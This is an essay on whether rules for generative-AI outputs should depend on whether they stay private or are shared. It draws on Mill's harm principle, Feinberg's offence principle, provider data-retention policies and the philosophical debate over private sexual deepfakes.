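# Should Rules for AI Outputs Depend on Whether They Stay Private or Are Shared?

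## What counts as private use, public distribution and a harm threshold

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. The best-known examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of what people request is harmless, but some outputs, such as a faked nude photograph, a forged speech or a recipe for a poison, could hurt someone. Governments, AI companies and social media services therefore set rules on what these systems may produce and how people may use the results.

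A rule for AI outputs can depend only on their content, or also on where they go. For example, a person who asks for a faked video may keep it private or post it online. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) distinguishes a conversation with a chatbot from publishing its output elsewhere on the internet, and holds that the two raise different questions. Brown notes that the conversation has no audience unless the user counts as an audience of one.

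The answer affects several parties. The requester is the person who asks an AI system for an output. The provider is the company that runs the system for the requester, and a platform is a service on which people share content with others. A company can be a provider and also run a platform, since many platforms now offer their own AI tools. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives TikTok's AI Alive as an example. The depicted person is a real person whom an output shows or describes, and who may not know that the output exists.

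### From request to public post

Suppose a requester types a prompt for a realistic video of a town's mayor admitting to taking bribes, a confession the mayor never made. The provider can refuse the request, ask a question about it or pass it to the model. If the model makes the video, the provider can inspect the file before the requester sees it. A generation-stage rule applies when the output is made. At that moment nobody knows where the video will go, and the requester may not have decided.

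On a hosted system, which runs on the provider's computers, the provider now holds a copy of the chat. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says the company keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats it has already separated from the account. Deleting a chat does not delete files the user saved to a library. OpenAI may keep even "temporary" chats for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day limit for deleted chats, but the company may keep a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as a breach of the usage policy.

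On a hosted system, a private output is much less private from the company than from other users. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that human reviewers read a subset of chats, that Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them, and that users should not enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. Courts can require companies to keep chats longer. In 2025, during a lawsuit by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have erased, and VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was preserving deleted and temporary chats. According to OpenAI, that obligation ended on September 26, 2025.

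A model that runs on a user's own computer leaves no copy of the user's text with a company. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it this way with a program such as Ollama. According to Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company has no access to prompts and responses processed locally. Ollama also offers cloud-hosted models, which do send text through the company's systems, though Ollama says it stores nothing after the request is finished.

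Models that people can run at home trail hosted models by months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run language models as capable as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI also found that the most capable open-weight models, which may need far more than one card, have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Someone whose request a provider refuses can therefore often try again at home, where no company checks it.

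So far the mayor's video is in private use because the requester has shown it to nobody. Distribution begins when the requester makes it available to at least one other person, whether through a message to a friend, a post in a closed group of thirty colleagues or a public upload. A rule that applies at any of these steps is a distribution-stage rule. Redistribution is the later spread of an output that began as private or that the requester shared with only a few people, such as when one of the thirty colleagues forwards the video to the local newspaper.

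In everyday speech, people call a message to a friend private, and many would say the same of a family group chat. Content sent to one person may also be accessible to others. Google warns that anyone who has the public link to an app made with Gemini's Canvas feature can view and edit the data saved in it, so a requester who sends the link to one friend depends on that friend not to pass it on. A law or company policy on "private" content has to specify which of these situations it covers.

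### The harm threshold and two ways to read the question

A harm threshold is the level of expected harm at which a rule requires an output to be refused, restricted, labeled or punished. Expected harm depends on both how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Medical ethics uses the same term. As Taylor explains, Douglas Diekema's Harm Threshold lets the state interfere with parents' medical decisions for a child only when those decisions put the child at significant risk of serious harm. That test might exclude both a remote chance of disaster and a near-certain minor injury.

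Such thresholds draw on the harm principle of the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, which allows society to restrict a person's liberty in order to prevent harm to others. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* points out that Mill allowed interference when conduct merely risks harm, as well as when it actually causes harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* says the risk must be substantial and the harm imminent. It limits "harm" to setbacks to important interests in which people have rights, which excludes mere offence.

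One rulebook can contain several harm thresholds. A modest risk may be enough to justify requiring a label on a video, since that burdens the requester little, but a prison sentence requires a considerably greater risk.

Asking whether the threshold should depend on distribution can mean two things. On the two-threshold reading, society should tolerate more harm in private than in public. Suppose harm is scored from 0 to 10, and the limit is 7 for private use and 4 for distribution. An output that would do 5 units of harm in either setting is then allowed in private and forbidden in public. Anyone who defends this needs to justify tolerating harm that a stricter rule might have prevented, for instance by arguing that enforcement in private would require intolerable snooping.

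On the one-threshold reading, the harm limit is 4 for both private use and public distribution, but private use usually does less harm. The mayor's video might score 1 on the requester's laptop and 8 on a platform in the week of an election. The same content can therefore be acceptable in private and unacceptable in public, even though society tolerates the same amount of harm in both settings.

Mill's best-known example about speech fits the one-threshold reading. He thought the press should be free to circulate the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law could punish someone for delivering the same opinion to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The danger depends on the circumstances in which the opinion is expressed. Audience size is a poor measure of that danger, since a newspaper may well have more readers than the mob has members. Similarly, a faked sexual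 image sent only to the victim's employer could do more damage than the same image shown to a thousand strangers who don't know who she is.

If an output does as much harm in private as in public, the one-threshold reading treats it no more leniently in private, whereas the two-threshold reading might. The two readings also require different evidence. Research could in principle settle how much damage private outputs do and how often they become public. Whether privacy is worth some extra harm is a moral judgment, which better data would inform but not decide.

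Someone who counts offence as a harm will see a wider gap between private use and distribution, since people rarely take offence at a file they never come across. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg considers a sexually explicit billboard in Times Square. He doubts that anyone could show a clear danger of injury to passers-by, yet thinks that even a dedicated liberal would struggle to defend the billboard. He concludes that a ban would probably have to rest on a separate principle against offence. Mill also allowed bans on public indecency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as hard to reconcile with his refusal to regulate offence elsewhere.

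### Five test cases

A violent short story is the mildest case. A graphic murder scene among invented characters depicts no real person, so any harm would have to come through the story's effect on its readers. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025), a study of how users experience moderation in AI tools, looked at creative requests in particular, partly because structured writing differs from ordinary chat in ways that may affect how well moderation works and what users expect of it.

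Sexual deepfakes of adults are realistic sexual images or videos of real people made without their consent. The humiliation and damage to the depicted person's reputation come largely from other people seeing the deepfake. People disagree about whether it already wrongs that person if it stays on the requester's computer and nobody else sees it.

The third case is a realistic video of a politician saying something they never said, like the one of the mayor. The requester knows the video is fake, so it deceives nobody unless someone else sees it. Posting it can deceive others, but can also have value as political expression. Brown imagines a user who posts a deepfake of Donald Trump kowtowing to Xi Jinping, and argues that it clearly communicates a political message which the user presumably endorses. Some viewers can still mistake such a video for evidence, even if others see it as satire.

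When a chatbot falsely accuses a named person, its answer may deceive the requester. For instance, someone asks about a prospective tenant, and the chatbot wrongly replies that the man has a conviction for fraud. The requester did not ask for a falsehood and has no reason to suspect one, although Google, for example, warns that its Gemini apps may produce inaccurate information about people. If the requester turns the man away, he loses a home even though the answer was never shared.

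Detailed instructions for causing mass harm, such as a working method for making a nerve agent, can lead to that harm if even one reader is willing to follow them. Publication would put them in front of more such readers, but the person who requested them could also use them without sharing them.

### Three positions

One position is that the same rules should apply to private and shared outputs, so content that a provider or a law forbids is forbidden whether or not the requester means to share it. Supporters can argue that private files leak, that nobody can verify a promise to keep them private, and that some content may wrong a person before anyone else sees it. However, a single rule either blocks a good deal of harmless private use or allows content that does damage once it is public.

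Another position is a laxer rule for private use, under which requesters may make and keep some content that they may not distribute. Both readings of the question can lead to this position, since one supporter may think that private outputs do less harm and another that people are entitled to more freedom in private. The difficulty is enforcement, because the laxer rule makes sense only if something stops or deters requesters at the moment of sharing.

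The remaining position is a rule that depends on the type of harm. It would treat the politician's video leniently in private, because the deception needs an audience, and would prohibit the nerve agent instructions in every setting. This rule is harder to write because outputs have to be sorted by how they cause harm, and the sexual image and the false accusation are difficult to classify.

A uniform harm threshold means tolerating the same amount of harm from private use as from public distribution. Someone who accepts this threshold can still favour a laxer content rule for private use, if private use is less harmful.

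### Why the provider usually has to decide first

All three positions have a timing problem, because the provider decides whether to produce an output before any distribution happens. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), which concerns artists' control over AI outputs that draw on their work, calls the possible contexts of use "near limitless", given the range of things a model can make and the reach of social media. A thousand people might send the provider the same request for the mayor's video, some as a joke for themselves and some to swing an election. The provider may not be able to tell them apart from the wording of the request, so its estimate of harm has to account for all of these uses.

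A provider can ask users what they plan to do with an output. One of the safety policies in *Compliance2LoRA* (2026), a paper on fitting a model's safety behaviour to different sets of rules, lets the system respond to a borderline request by asking about its purpose. This helps when an honest user has worded a request unclearly. But a dishonest user will give whatever answer gets the request accepted, and an honest one may keep a video private for a month and then decide to share it.

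Rules about what a model may generate can also leave out the audience. *ARMOR* (2025), a paper on making language models safer, lists content that models should not create, including verifiably false claims about a living person that are likely to injure that person's reputation, and material that enables the creation of weapons of mass destruction. Neither entry mentions who will see the output. This makes little difference for weapons, but a reputation depends on what other people think, so whoever applies the defamation entry has to assume an audience without knowing whether there will be one.

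The provider loses most of its control over a video once the requester downloads it. It may still have a copy, and it can review the conversation later, but it cannot remove the video from a group chat. *Yes, But Not Always* proposes letting artists consent to AI use of their work on the condition that the outputs stay within certain channels, and acknowledges that this could require platforms such as YouTube and TikTok to follow the artists' terms.

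A company that runs both the AI tool and the platform is better placed, because it can apply one rule when a user makes a video and another when the user posts it. Gao and colleagues examined 40 popular social media platforms and found safeguards on both generating and distributing output from platforms' built-in AI tools. But a user can still save the file and post it somewhere else. A developer that releases an open-weight model has to decide what to allow before anyone has made a request.

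## The argument for leaving private use alone

People who want a laxer rule for private use make four main arguments: private use concerns nobody else, it is a form of thinking, nobody could police it without reading private conversations, and it leaves room for valuable work people would not publish. The violent short story is a useful test of these arguments because it depicts no real person. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a graphic story in which one invented neighbour murders another. He reads it, has the chatbot rewrite the ending, and shows it to nobody.

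### Conduct that concerns only the requester

Under the harm principle that Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859), an adult's own good is a reason to argue with him, but not to compel him. Mill then describes a sphere of conduct that affects only the person himself, or affects others only with their free and informed consent. It includes thoughts, feelings, tastes and pursuits. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

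1. Society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others.
2. An output that nobody else sees affects only the requester.
3. Society may therefore not stop an adult from making and keeping such an output.

Mill treats publishing an opinion separately because it concerns other people. He still protects it, because he considers the freedom to publish almost as important as freedom of thought and inseparable from it in practice.

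The second premise is the weak one, and Mill himself raises the main objection to it, which is that nobody is entirely isolated. A man who ruins himself also hurts his family and creditors, and may set a bad example. Mill replies by separating definite damage, or a definite risk of it, from injury that is merely possible or indirect. He argues that society may punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, but should not punish a man simply for being drunk. He thinks society should put up with the possible or indirect injury for the sake of freedom.

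Mill's argument, then, does not protect every output that stays private. Instructions for a nerve agent create a definite risk even while they are only on the requester's computer, and a false answer about a prospective tenant can keep him from getting a home. The murder story does neither. It might conceivably move its reader to violence, but so might many novels. Mill did, however, think the law could penalise a man for getting drunk if he had already been convicted of drunken violence. By the same reasoning, a court could bar a man who had acted out one of these stories from requesting more, without restricting anyone else.

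A story about the man's actual neighbour would be harder to place, and people disagree sharply about private sexual images of real people.

### Is the requester alone?

Unlike someone writing in a diary, the man with the murder story has a company's computers write it for him. Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that chatbots feel private, although no duty of confidentiality like a doctor's or lawyer's applies to them.

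The company's involvement does not by itself take the story out of Mill's sphere, which includes willing helpers. Mill argues that if people are free to do something, others must be free to advise them to do it. He hesitates only when the adviser makes a living from the advice, as with the keeper of a gambling house. He gives arguments on both sides but declines to say whether the law may punish the keeper while the gambler goes free.

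A provider also profits from what its customers do in private and may want them to do more of it. But the man came to the chatbot with his own idea for a story, which makes the provider more like Mill's seller of alcohol. Mill opposed banning such sellers, because people need them for legitimate purposes, but he thought their interest in encouraging excess justified special restrictions. A state that followed Mill could stop a provider from pushing ever more violent stories on its users and still leave the man free to ask for one.

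Mill also thought that a ban on selling a product mainly infringes the buyer's liberty, even when the product is poison. If people used poison only for murder, he thought, the state could rightly prohibit its sale. Because it has other uses, he preferred a warning label and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. A provider that logs requests about dangerous chemicals does something similar. A register of people who ask for murder stories would be much harder to justify, because the link between such requests and any crime is so weak.

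### Writing as a form of thinking

International human rights law protects thought more strongly than expression. *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR), explains that freedom of thought is generally understood to be absolute, so states may not limit it even in an emergency. They may limit expression, for instance to protect public safety or the rights of others. The brief also lists four possible parts of the right to freedom of thought, from a 2021 United Nations report: people need not reveal their thoughts, nobody may punish them for their thoughts, nobody may alter their thoughts by improper means, and states must create conditions in which thought can be free.

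The moral argument for private use is that some AI conversations deserve this stronger protection. It rests on the assumptions that thought should be free whatever its content, that some writing and drawing is itself thinking, and that working with an AI system can be thinking in the same sense.

The claim about writing has a long history in philosophy. In *Your mind needs you!*, the psychologist McCarthy-Jones (2025) draws on a test that Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998, under which a process that would count as thought inside the head also counts as thought outside it. Doing a sum with pen and paper passes, and a notebook may serve as memory for someone with dementia. McCarthy-Jones adds the example of Winston Smith in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, who thinks by writing in his diary. Blitz (2010) had already brought the idea into American constitutional theory in *Freedom of Thought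 for the Extended Mind*.

McCarthy-Jones believes that some conversations with ChatGPT also qualify. In a later essay, *The state can read your mind*, he mentions a British technology secretary who had to hand over his ChatGPT conversations in 2025. He argues that the state should have no more access to half-formed typing than it has to a person's mind. *What Is Thought and What Makes It Free?* (2025), which he wrote with the philosopher Joel Walmsley, sets a narrower limit. It gives diaries and internet searches absolute protection only when people use them to govern their own lives, and gives it to thinking aloud with others only when the aim is to find the truth. A man who writes about murder to understand his own rage might qualify, but one who only wants a thrilling evening probably wouldn't.

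It is less clear that the chatbot's sentences are his thoughts. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) place AI-assisted creation between work that a person directs from within and processes that extend the mind outward. They call it "midtended" because it may be a hybrid of human and machine. The philosopher Fisher, whose work Brown discusses, argues that users control too little of the output to count as its sole author, since the model makes many of the detailed choices. This is persuasive if the man typed one line and received ten pages, but much less so if he reworked every scene. It also overlooks that a novel can change how someone thinks even though another person wrote every word, so the man may be thinking with the story without being its author.

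Another difficulty is explaining why thought should be absolutely free. McCarthy-Jones distinguishes an argument from "impotence", that thoughts cannot directly harm others, from an argument from "importance", that thought is too valuable to limit even if it can. These match the two readings of the harm threshold. If private thinking should be free because it is harmless, the same threshold can apply in private and in public, and the nerve agent instructions fail it once they exist in a usable form. If it should be free because it is so valuable, society has to accept more harm in private than in public. The murder story is acceptable on either view, but few people would extend the argument from importance to the nerve agent instructions.

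### What enforcement would require

Mill accepted that society should sometimes leave harmful conduct unpunished, because trying to control it would do more damage than the conduct itself. For AI outputs, the damage would come from surveillance, because finding private stories that break a rule means checking the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

Providers already review some private conversations. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) reports on Jesse Van Rootselaar, whom the authorities identified as the shooter in an attack in British Columbia. OpenAI said that her messages to ChatGPT had automatically triggered an internal review involving staff. The company banned her account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it found no evidence of imminent plans. Christakis discusses the case alongside a shooting at Florida State University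 and an armed police call-out in Strasbourg, and finds that the public can see almost nothing of the companies' criteria, how many conversations they refer or how often they are wrong. Newman's *'AI privilege' debate looms large as chatbots are entrusted with users' secrets* (2026) reports that such cases have fuelled a wider dispute over how companies should respond when users reveal plans for violence.

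Violent fiction is hard to screen for real threats, as some invented figures show. Suppose users hold 10 million conversations a year that contain violent stories, and 100 of those involve someone who is planning an attack. If a filter catches 99 of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will also flag about 100,000 innocent conversations. Staff who review every flagged conversation will read about a thousand innocent ones for each planner they find, and the man's murder story could be among them.

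The argument is weaker against automatic refusals than against punishment, which requires someone to look for evidence. A filter can block a request for a story without any employee reading the conversation or any record reaching the police. It will still block some innocent requests, but this intrudes on privacy far less than human review does.

Not every law needs constant monitoring. A legislature could ban possession of certain files and rely on police finding them while investigating something else. Enforcement would be patchy, but the threat might still deter some people. This may be the only option, short of searching people's devices, when someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer, because no company sees the output. The strength of the surveillance argument therefore depends on how the state or the provider plans to find violations.

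### Room for drafts, fiction and research

Private use also has value of its own. In Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought*, the policy consultant Caroline De Cock compares a chatbot conversation to trying out ideas on a friend or making notes in a notebook. She concludes that providers should separate private use from public broadcasting, leaving people free to explore in private conversations even though public content may need stricter moderation. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a free speech researcher, argues in Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) that heavy restrictions on a chatbot's answers narrow the range of perspectives available to the person who asks, even if nobody else will see the answers.

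This argument supports a laxer rule only if private work requires content that would be unacceptable in public. The murder story doesn't meet that condition, since bookshops sell graphic crime novels, and a rule that allows people to publish such a story already allows them to draft it. The argument matters more for material that would do harm if it circulated. A historian might ask for a persuasive piece of wartime propaganda to see how it works, or a woman might write a vicious letter to her father that she never intends to send. Both uses depend on keeping the text private.

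Private use could deserve a laxer rule even if private speech is less valuable than shared speech, as long as keeping it private reduces the harm more than the value. Brown holds that freedom of expression gets most of its value from communication, and that speaking alone serves only a small fraction of the interests that freedom protects. If so, a private story has a weaker claim to protection than a published one. But Brown also cites the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who argues that speech helps people develop a mental life and become distinct individuals. Drafting and self-exploration plainly serve that interest.

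Privacy also removes a safeguard. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, told Index on Censorship that people receive a chatbot's advice in their bedrooms, where nobody else can disagree with it. He worries that this can lead to conspiracy theories and distrust of democracy. Because he is concerned about chatbots that persuade, his point is more relevant to the historian's propaganda than to the murder story, unless the story's reader starts to take the killer's side.

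### Offence needs a witness

Some people object to the murder story because they find it disgusting, not because they think it will injure anyone. Under Feinberg's offence principle, set out in *Offense to Others*, such disgust can be a reason for a criminal ban if the ban would probably prevent serious offence to other people and no less burdensome measure would work as well. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, explains that Feinberg saw offence as a kind of nuisance, like a foul smell. Feinberg asks readers to imagine riding a bus to an important appointment while other passengers eat vomit or mutilate a corpse. The reader cannot reasonably be expected to get off, and the offence restricts her liberty by taking over her attention.

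As Simpson notes, people can be harmed without knowing it, but they have to feel offence to be offended. A story that nobody else reads can't offend anyone else, so the offence principle counts against displaying an output but gives no reason to stop someone from keeping it. It also gives little reason to stop someone from sharing the story with willing readers. Feinberg gives less weight to offence that is mild, easy to avoid or voluntarily encountered, and a horror forum with a clear warning meets at least the last two conditions. The case for restricting offensive outputs therefore depends more on whether the audience is willing than on whether the outputs are shared.

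A critic might reply that merely knowing people keep such stories offends her. Feinberg answers that anyone who wants to punish unwitnessed and harmless acts must appeal either to the offence principle or to legal moralism, the view that immorality is itself a reason for legal coercion (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others*, 2023). The offence principle does little to support her, because she can think about something else far more easily than a passenger can leave the bus. Mill argues that a person's feeling for his own opinion and another's offence at it are no more equal than an owner's wish to keep a purse and a thief's wish to take it.

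Simpson accepts that being offended can restrict a person's liberty, but he argues that legal protection from offence can encourage people to take offence more readily, and so may increase the total amount of offence. If he is right, the case for restricting even public display is weaker than Feinberg thought.

### Does private consumption damage character?

Legal moralists think the law can have a reason to forbid a private act even if it injures nobody. The modern debate began in Britain with the Wolfenden Report, which recommended no longer prosecuting men for consensual homosexual acts in private. *Social Cohesion and the Legal Enforcement of Morality* quotes the report's claim that some private morality and immorality is "not the law's business". Patrick Devlin, a High Court judge, replied in a 1959 lecture that a shared morality holds society together. The Victorian Web's *Devlin's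 Disintegration Thesis* explains his view that even private immorality can threaten society's existence, and that the law may suppress it as it suppresses treason.

Devlin thought the law should tolerate as much individual freedom as society could safely bear and respect privacy as far as possible, so he did not want it to punish every vice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* likewise stresses that legal moralists see immorality as a reason for coercion that other considerations can outweigh. A legal moralist could condemn the murder story and still oppose a ban because enforcing it would require surveillance.

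The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked Devlin's comparison with treason, and by the mid-1960s most criminal law theorists thought Hart had won. But Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin’s The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, notes that well over half the contributors to a 2013 journal issue on the debate thought Devlin had the better argument. Still, later events weakened Devlin's main example. England and Wales legalised private homosexual acts between men over 21 in 1967, and society did not disintegrate. Mill had warned that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it is likely to interfere wrongly.

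Devlin's point about numbers is harder to dismiss. He thought one man getting drunk every night might not matter, but asked what would become of a society in which half the population did. Chatbots can produce violent stories for millions of people every day, each fitted to the reader's taste. If that made people more violent, Mill's harm principle would already give society a reason to act. Devlin argued separately that society may act against a habit because it weakens a shared morality, even if nobody can point to a victim.

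Virtue ethicists, who judge conduct by the character it expresses and forms, may object even to private uses that affect no one else. They can argue that someone who enjoys cruelty night after night becomes a worse person. Mill partly agrees. He calls cruelty and malice moral vices, unlike mere foolishness, and thinks they deserve disapproval. But banning certain stories would be a poor way to discourage these vices, because people read the same text for different reasons. A novelist may read a murder scene to understand the victim's terror, while another reader savours the cruelty.

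### State punishment and company refusal

Even if the man has a right to keep his story, that right doesn't oblige a company to write it. It protects him from punishment by the state but doesn't require anyone to help him. Similarly, a novelist may write whatever she likes at home, but no ghostwriter has to help her. Mill also thought people could avoid someone whose tastes they despised, as long as they did not set out to punish him.

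In *AI + 1A*, a paper on American free speech law, Barthold (2026) argues that people have a right to receive AI outputs and judge them for themselves, and that AI companies have a right to shape their own safeguards. If he is right, the state may neither ban the murder story nor order a company to write it. Courts have separately protected private possession in some cases.

The main reply is that a handful of companies control access to the technology. Tech Policy Press' *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* attributes a few corporations' power over how people think partly to market concentration. If all these companies refuse the same request, the user may be little better off than under a legal ban, and complaints about excessive refusals become more serious. The legal scholar Nita Farahany defends a right to "cognitive liberty" that includes access to technologies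 that change our brains. Someone who counts chatbots among these technologies could argue that a provider's refusal interferes with the user's mind, though a right to use a tool does not by itself oblige anyone to sell it.

Brown discusses a citizen's right to information as another possible basis for a user's claim to be given an output. Under one version of this right, governments should leave information providers alone. Under another, governments may intervene, which could even justify forcing chatbots to answer questions on controversial topics. Both versions rest on a democracy's need for informed citizens, so the right might help someone whose chatbot refuses to discuss abortion, but it gives little support to the man who wants a murder story.

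The strength of the concentration argument depends on what alternatives people have. The man can write the story himself or download an open-weight model, and a model some months behind the best can still write a murder scene. People have fewer options if they lack a suitable computer or the skill to run a model on it, or if only the newest hosted models can do their task. If the government has pressed the companies to refuse, the refusal is no longer just a private choice, and the arguments against state interference apply again.

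Companies can also ban the man's account or report him to the police. If a company refuses his request, he loses only one story, but a ban takes away a tool he may use for his job. If the company reports him, officers may come to his door over something he wrote for himself.

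## Whether a sexual image of a real person wrongs them if nobody else sees it

A sexual deepfake uses a real person, whereas the man with the murder story invented his characters, so nobody could complain that he had used them. If the requester shows the deepfake to nobody, it is hard to say what the depicted person has lost, yet many people feel that the requester has done something to her.

### The pervert's dilemma

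The philosopher Carl Öhman turned this feeling into a puzzle in 2020. Suppose Anna posts ordinary videos of herself online. Ben knows she would object, but feeds them into an AI system that puts her face on a performer in a pornographic film. Öhman adds two conditions: Anna can never find out, and Ben cannot pass the video on to anyone. These conditions rule out distress, blackmail and damage to her reputation. Öhman then sets out three claims:

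1. It is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone without their explicit consent.
2. It is normally permissible to have private sexual fantasies about someone without their consent.
3. Under the two conditions, there is no morally relevant difference between making the deepfake and having the fantasy.

Each claim looks plausible, but they cannot all be true. Rejecting the first means accepting Ben's video, and rejecting the second means condemning a very common kind of daydream. Most philosophers who have replied to Öhman therefore look for a difference that would show the third is false.

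Öhman considers two obvious candidates for the moral difference between a video and a fantasy. One is that making a video might take more effort and so show more ill will, but a long, detailed daydream also takes effort, and Ben's video may need only a click. The other is that a video, unlike a fantasy, is a physical thing that other people could see. Öhman replies that the video would still seem wrong if nobody could ever share it.

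The second claim covers only ordinary fantasies. Some philosophers think that no fantasy can be immoral, while others condemn fantasies that feed an immoral desire, such as a desire to rape. Öhman need not settle that dispute, because he thinks Ben's video seems wrong even if it shows nothing that would be objectionable in a daydream.

### Öhman's own way out

Öhman's solution is to ask how much context a moral judgment should consider. If we know only that one person made a private video of another, he finds no reason to judge it more harshly than a fantasy. But he thinks this description leaves out the most important fact, that sexual deepfakes belong to a social practice that degrades women. Benn (2025) reports in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* that the security company Deeptrace found in 2019 that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99% of those used women's faces. Those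 figures are old, and a survey of online videos cannot count the ones people keep to themselves.

Öhman argues that the practice of making sexual deepfakes can be harmful as a whole even though no single video makes the practice, just as no single grain makes a heap of sand. Sexual fantasies, he argues, are not tied in the same way to one sex or to any identifiable system of oppression. This also explains why a deepfake of a famous actress might seem worse than one of a former president, even if neither ever finds out. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, likewise treats such images as instruments of gendered power and places the main harm in making and circulating them without consent, whether or not they fool anyone.

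Critics have raised two objections to this solution. In *Deepfakes at face value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) asks readers to replace the woman in Öhman's case with a rich, white, heterosexual Western man. He expects most people to think that the man is wronged too, although he is not a victim of gender oppression. Benn accepts that pornography may harm women as a group but points out that this does not explain why the depicted person has a complaint of her own.

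It is also unclear how a video that only Ben sees contributes to the practice. It cannot influence other men, though it may harden his own attitudes. If he paid a company for it, he helped fund a business that makes such videos, but if he used an open-weight model at home, he paid nobody. To condemn him, Öhman would need to add that people should not take part in a harmful practice even when their own part makes no difference. Some people accept a similar principle about pollution. Öhman instead concludes that the practice is wrong but the isolated act is as permissible as a fantasy, so his solution keeps the first claim only in a weakened form.

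### Domination and social identity

*Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) describes three ways deepfakes can hurt the people they depict. The first is "illocutionary harm", which people suffer when someone wrongly forces them to speak. The paper's example is a politician who has to hold a press conference to deny that he had sex with a pig. Even if everyone believes him, he should not have had to say it. Ben's video cannot do this to Anna unless word of it gets out.

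The second is "panoptic gaslighting", in which someone uses a stream of slightly altered videos to make a victim doubt her own memory. The victim is the only audience this needs. Rini and Cohen cite an experiment in which people shown faked footage of themselves cheating in a gambling game were willing to sign false confessions. So Ben could harm Anna by showing a fake only to her, though that would already be distribution.

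Only the third, "virtual domination", might apply to a video that stays hidden. Rini and Cohen argue that sexual deepfakes turn real women into digital toys that do whatever the user demands. They think the appeal lies in power as well as sexual pleasure, because users ask for particular women, including former girlfriends and acquaintances. Much of their evidence comes from online forums where men ordered custom videos and encouraged one another. Ben has no such audience, and he has gained no power over Anna's life. He may still be guilty of domination if it means treating her as an object, but so may a man who merely imagines controlling her.

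In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), the philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not always wrong. She asks whether the depicted person would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what the maker intended. She ties the wrong to people's control over their likeness. She argues that because image and voice are closely linked to identity, people should have a fundamental moral right to protection against the manipulation of hyper-realistic digital representations of them.

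Taken literally, that right could cover Ben's video, since he manipulated Anna's image in a way she would reject. But Kirkpatrick reads de Ruiter as defending a person's right to be the main author of her social identity, meaning who she is in the eyes of others. On that reading, a video nobody else sees doesn't change Anna's social identity. De Ruiter's account therefore applies clearly to distribution, but much less certainly to private use.

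Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins openly accept this limit. In 2023 they argued that people have a right not to have others tamper with their social identity, because they need some control over their relationships. Distributing a deliberately "non-veridical" representation, one that shows things that did not happen, violates this right. Realistic video is especially worrying because viewers find it hard to doubt what they seem to see. Story and Jenkins think it is inherently wrong to distribute a sexual deepfake without consent, at least unless something weightier justifies it. They find private use troubling too, partly because false impressions can linger in the maker's mind and affect how he treats the person depicted, but they doubt that it is inherently wrong. They say tampering is intentional, and Ben could make the image without intending to change Anna's relationships.

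Kirkpatrick tests Story and Jenkins's view with the case of a pornographic actor. Someone films a body double repeating one of the actor's real scenes frame by frame, then uses AI to add the actor's face. The video shows only what the actor has already done in public, but Kirkpatrick thinks its maker still wrongs the actor. Story and Jenkins could answer that the video is false in one respect, because it passes for a recording of the actor. That answer works less well if the maker clearly labels the video as a copy.

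### Consent and authority without harm

Benn starts with real photographs. A couple recorded by a hidden camera while having sex in a holiday flat agreed to the sex but not to the recording, so she concludes that a sexual image requires separate consent. She argues that this requirement also covers deepfakes, because an image can be "of" a person in two ways.

An image can be connected to a real person in two ways. It can look enough like her that people recognise her, or it can have a material connection to her, as a photograph does because the camera recorded light from her body. A blurred photograph of someone's back is still a photograph of her, even if she could not pick it out herself. Likeness alone may not be enough to make an image a depiction of someone. Benn borrows the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill.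 The ant has not depicted Churchill, because it knows nothing about him.

Benn denies that editing breaks the connection. Photographers combined negatives as early as the 1850s, and phone filters now change a picture before the user takes it, so she sees no sharp line between a photograph and a doctored one. The connection would be too weak if, for instance, Ben borrowed a single pixel for a stranger's skin tone, but his actual video is nowhere near that point. Benn therefore thinks that Ben wrongs Anna by making it, whatever research finds about the effects of pornography. She thinks that sexual images of children always wrong them, because children cannot consent.

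A sceptic can ask why this use of a picture requires consent, since Ben needs no permission to describe Anna in his diary. The hidden camera reveals something the couple kept private, but Benn concedes that a deepfake does not intrude on Anna's actual private affairs. Benn replies that a loss of privacy is itself a violation only when the person did not consent to it. That may be true, but it does not show that sexual fakes require consent.

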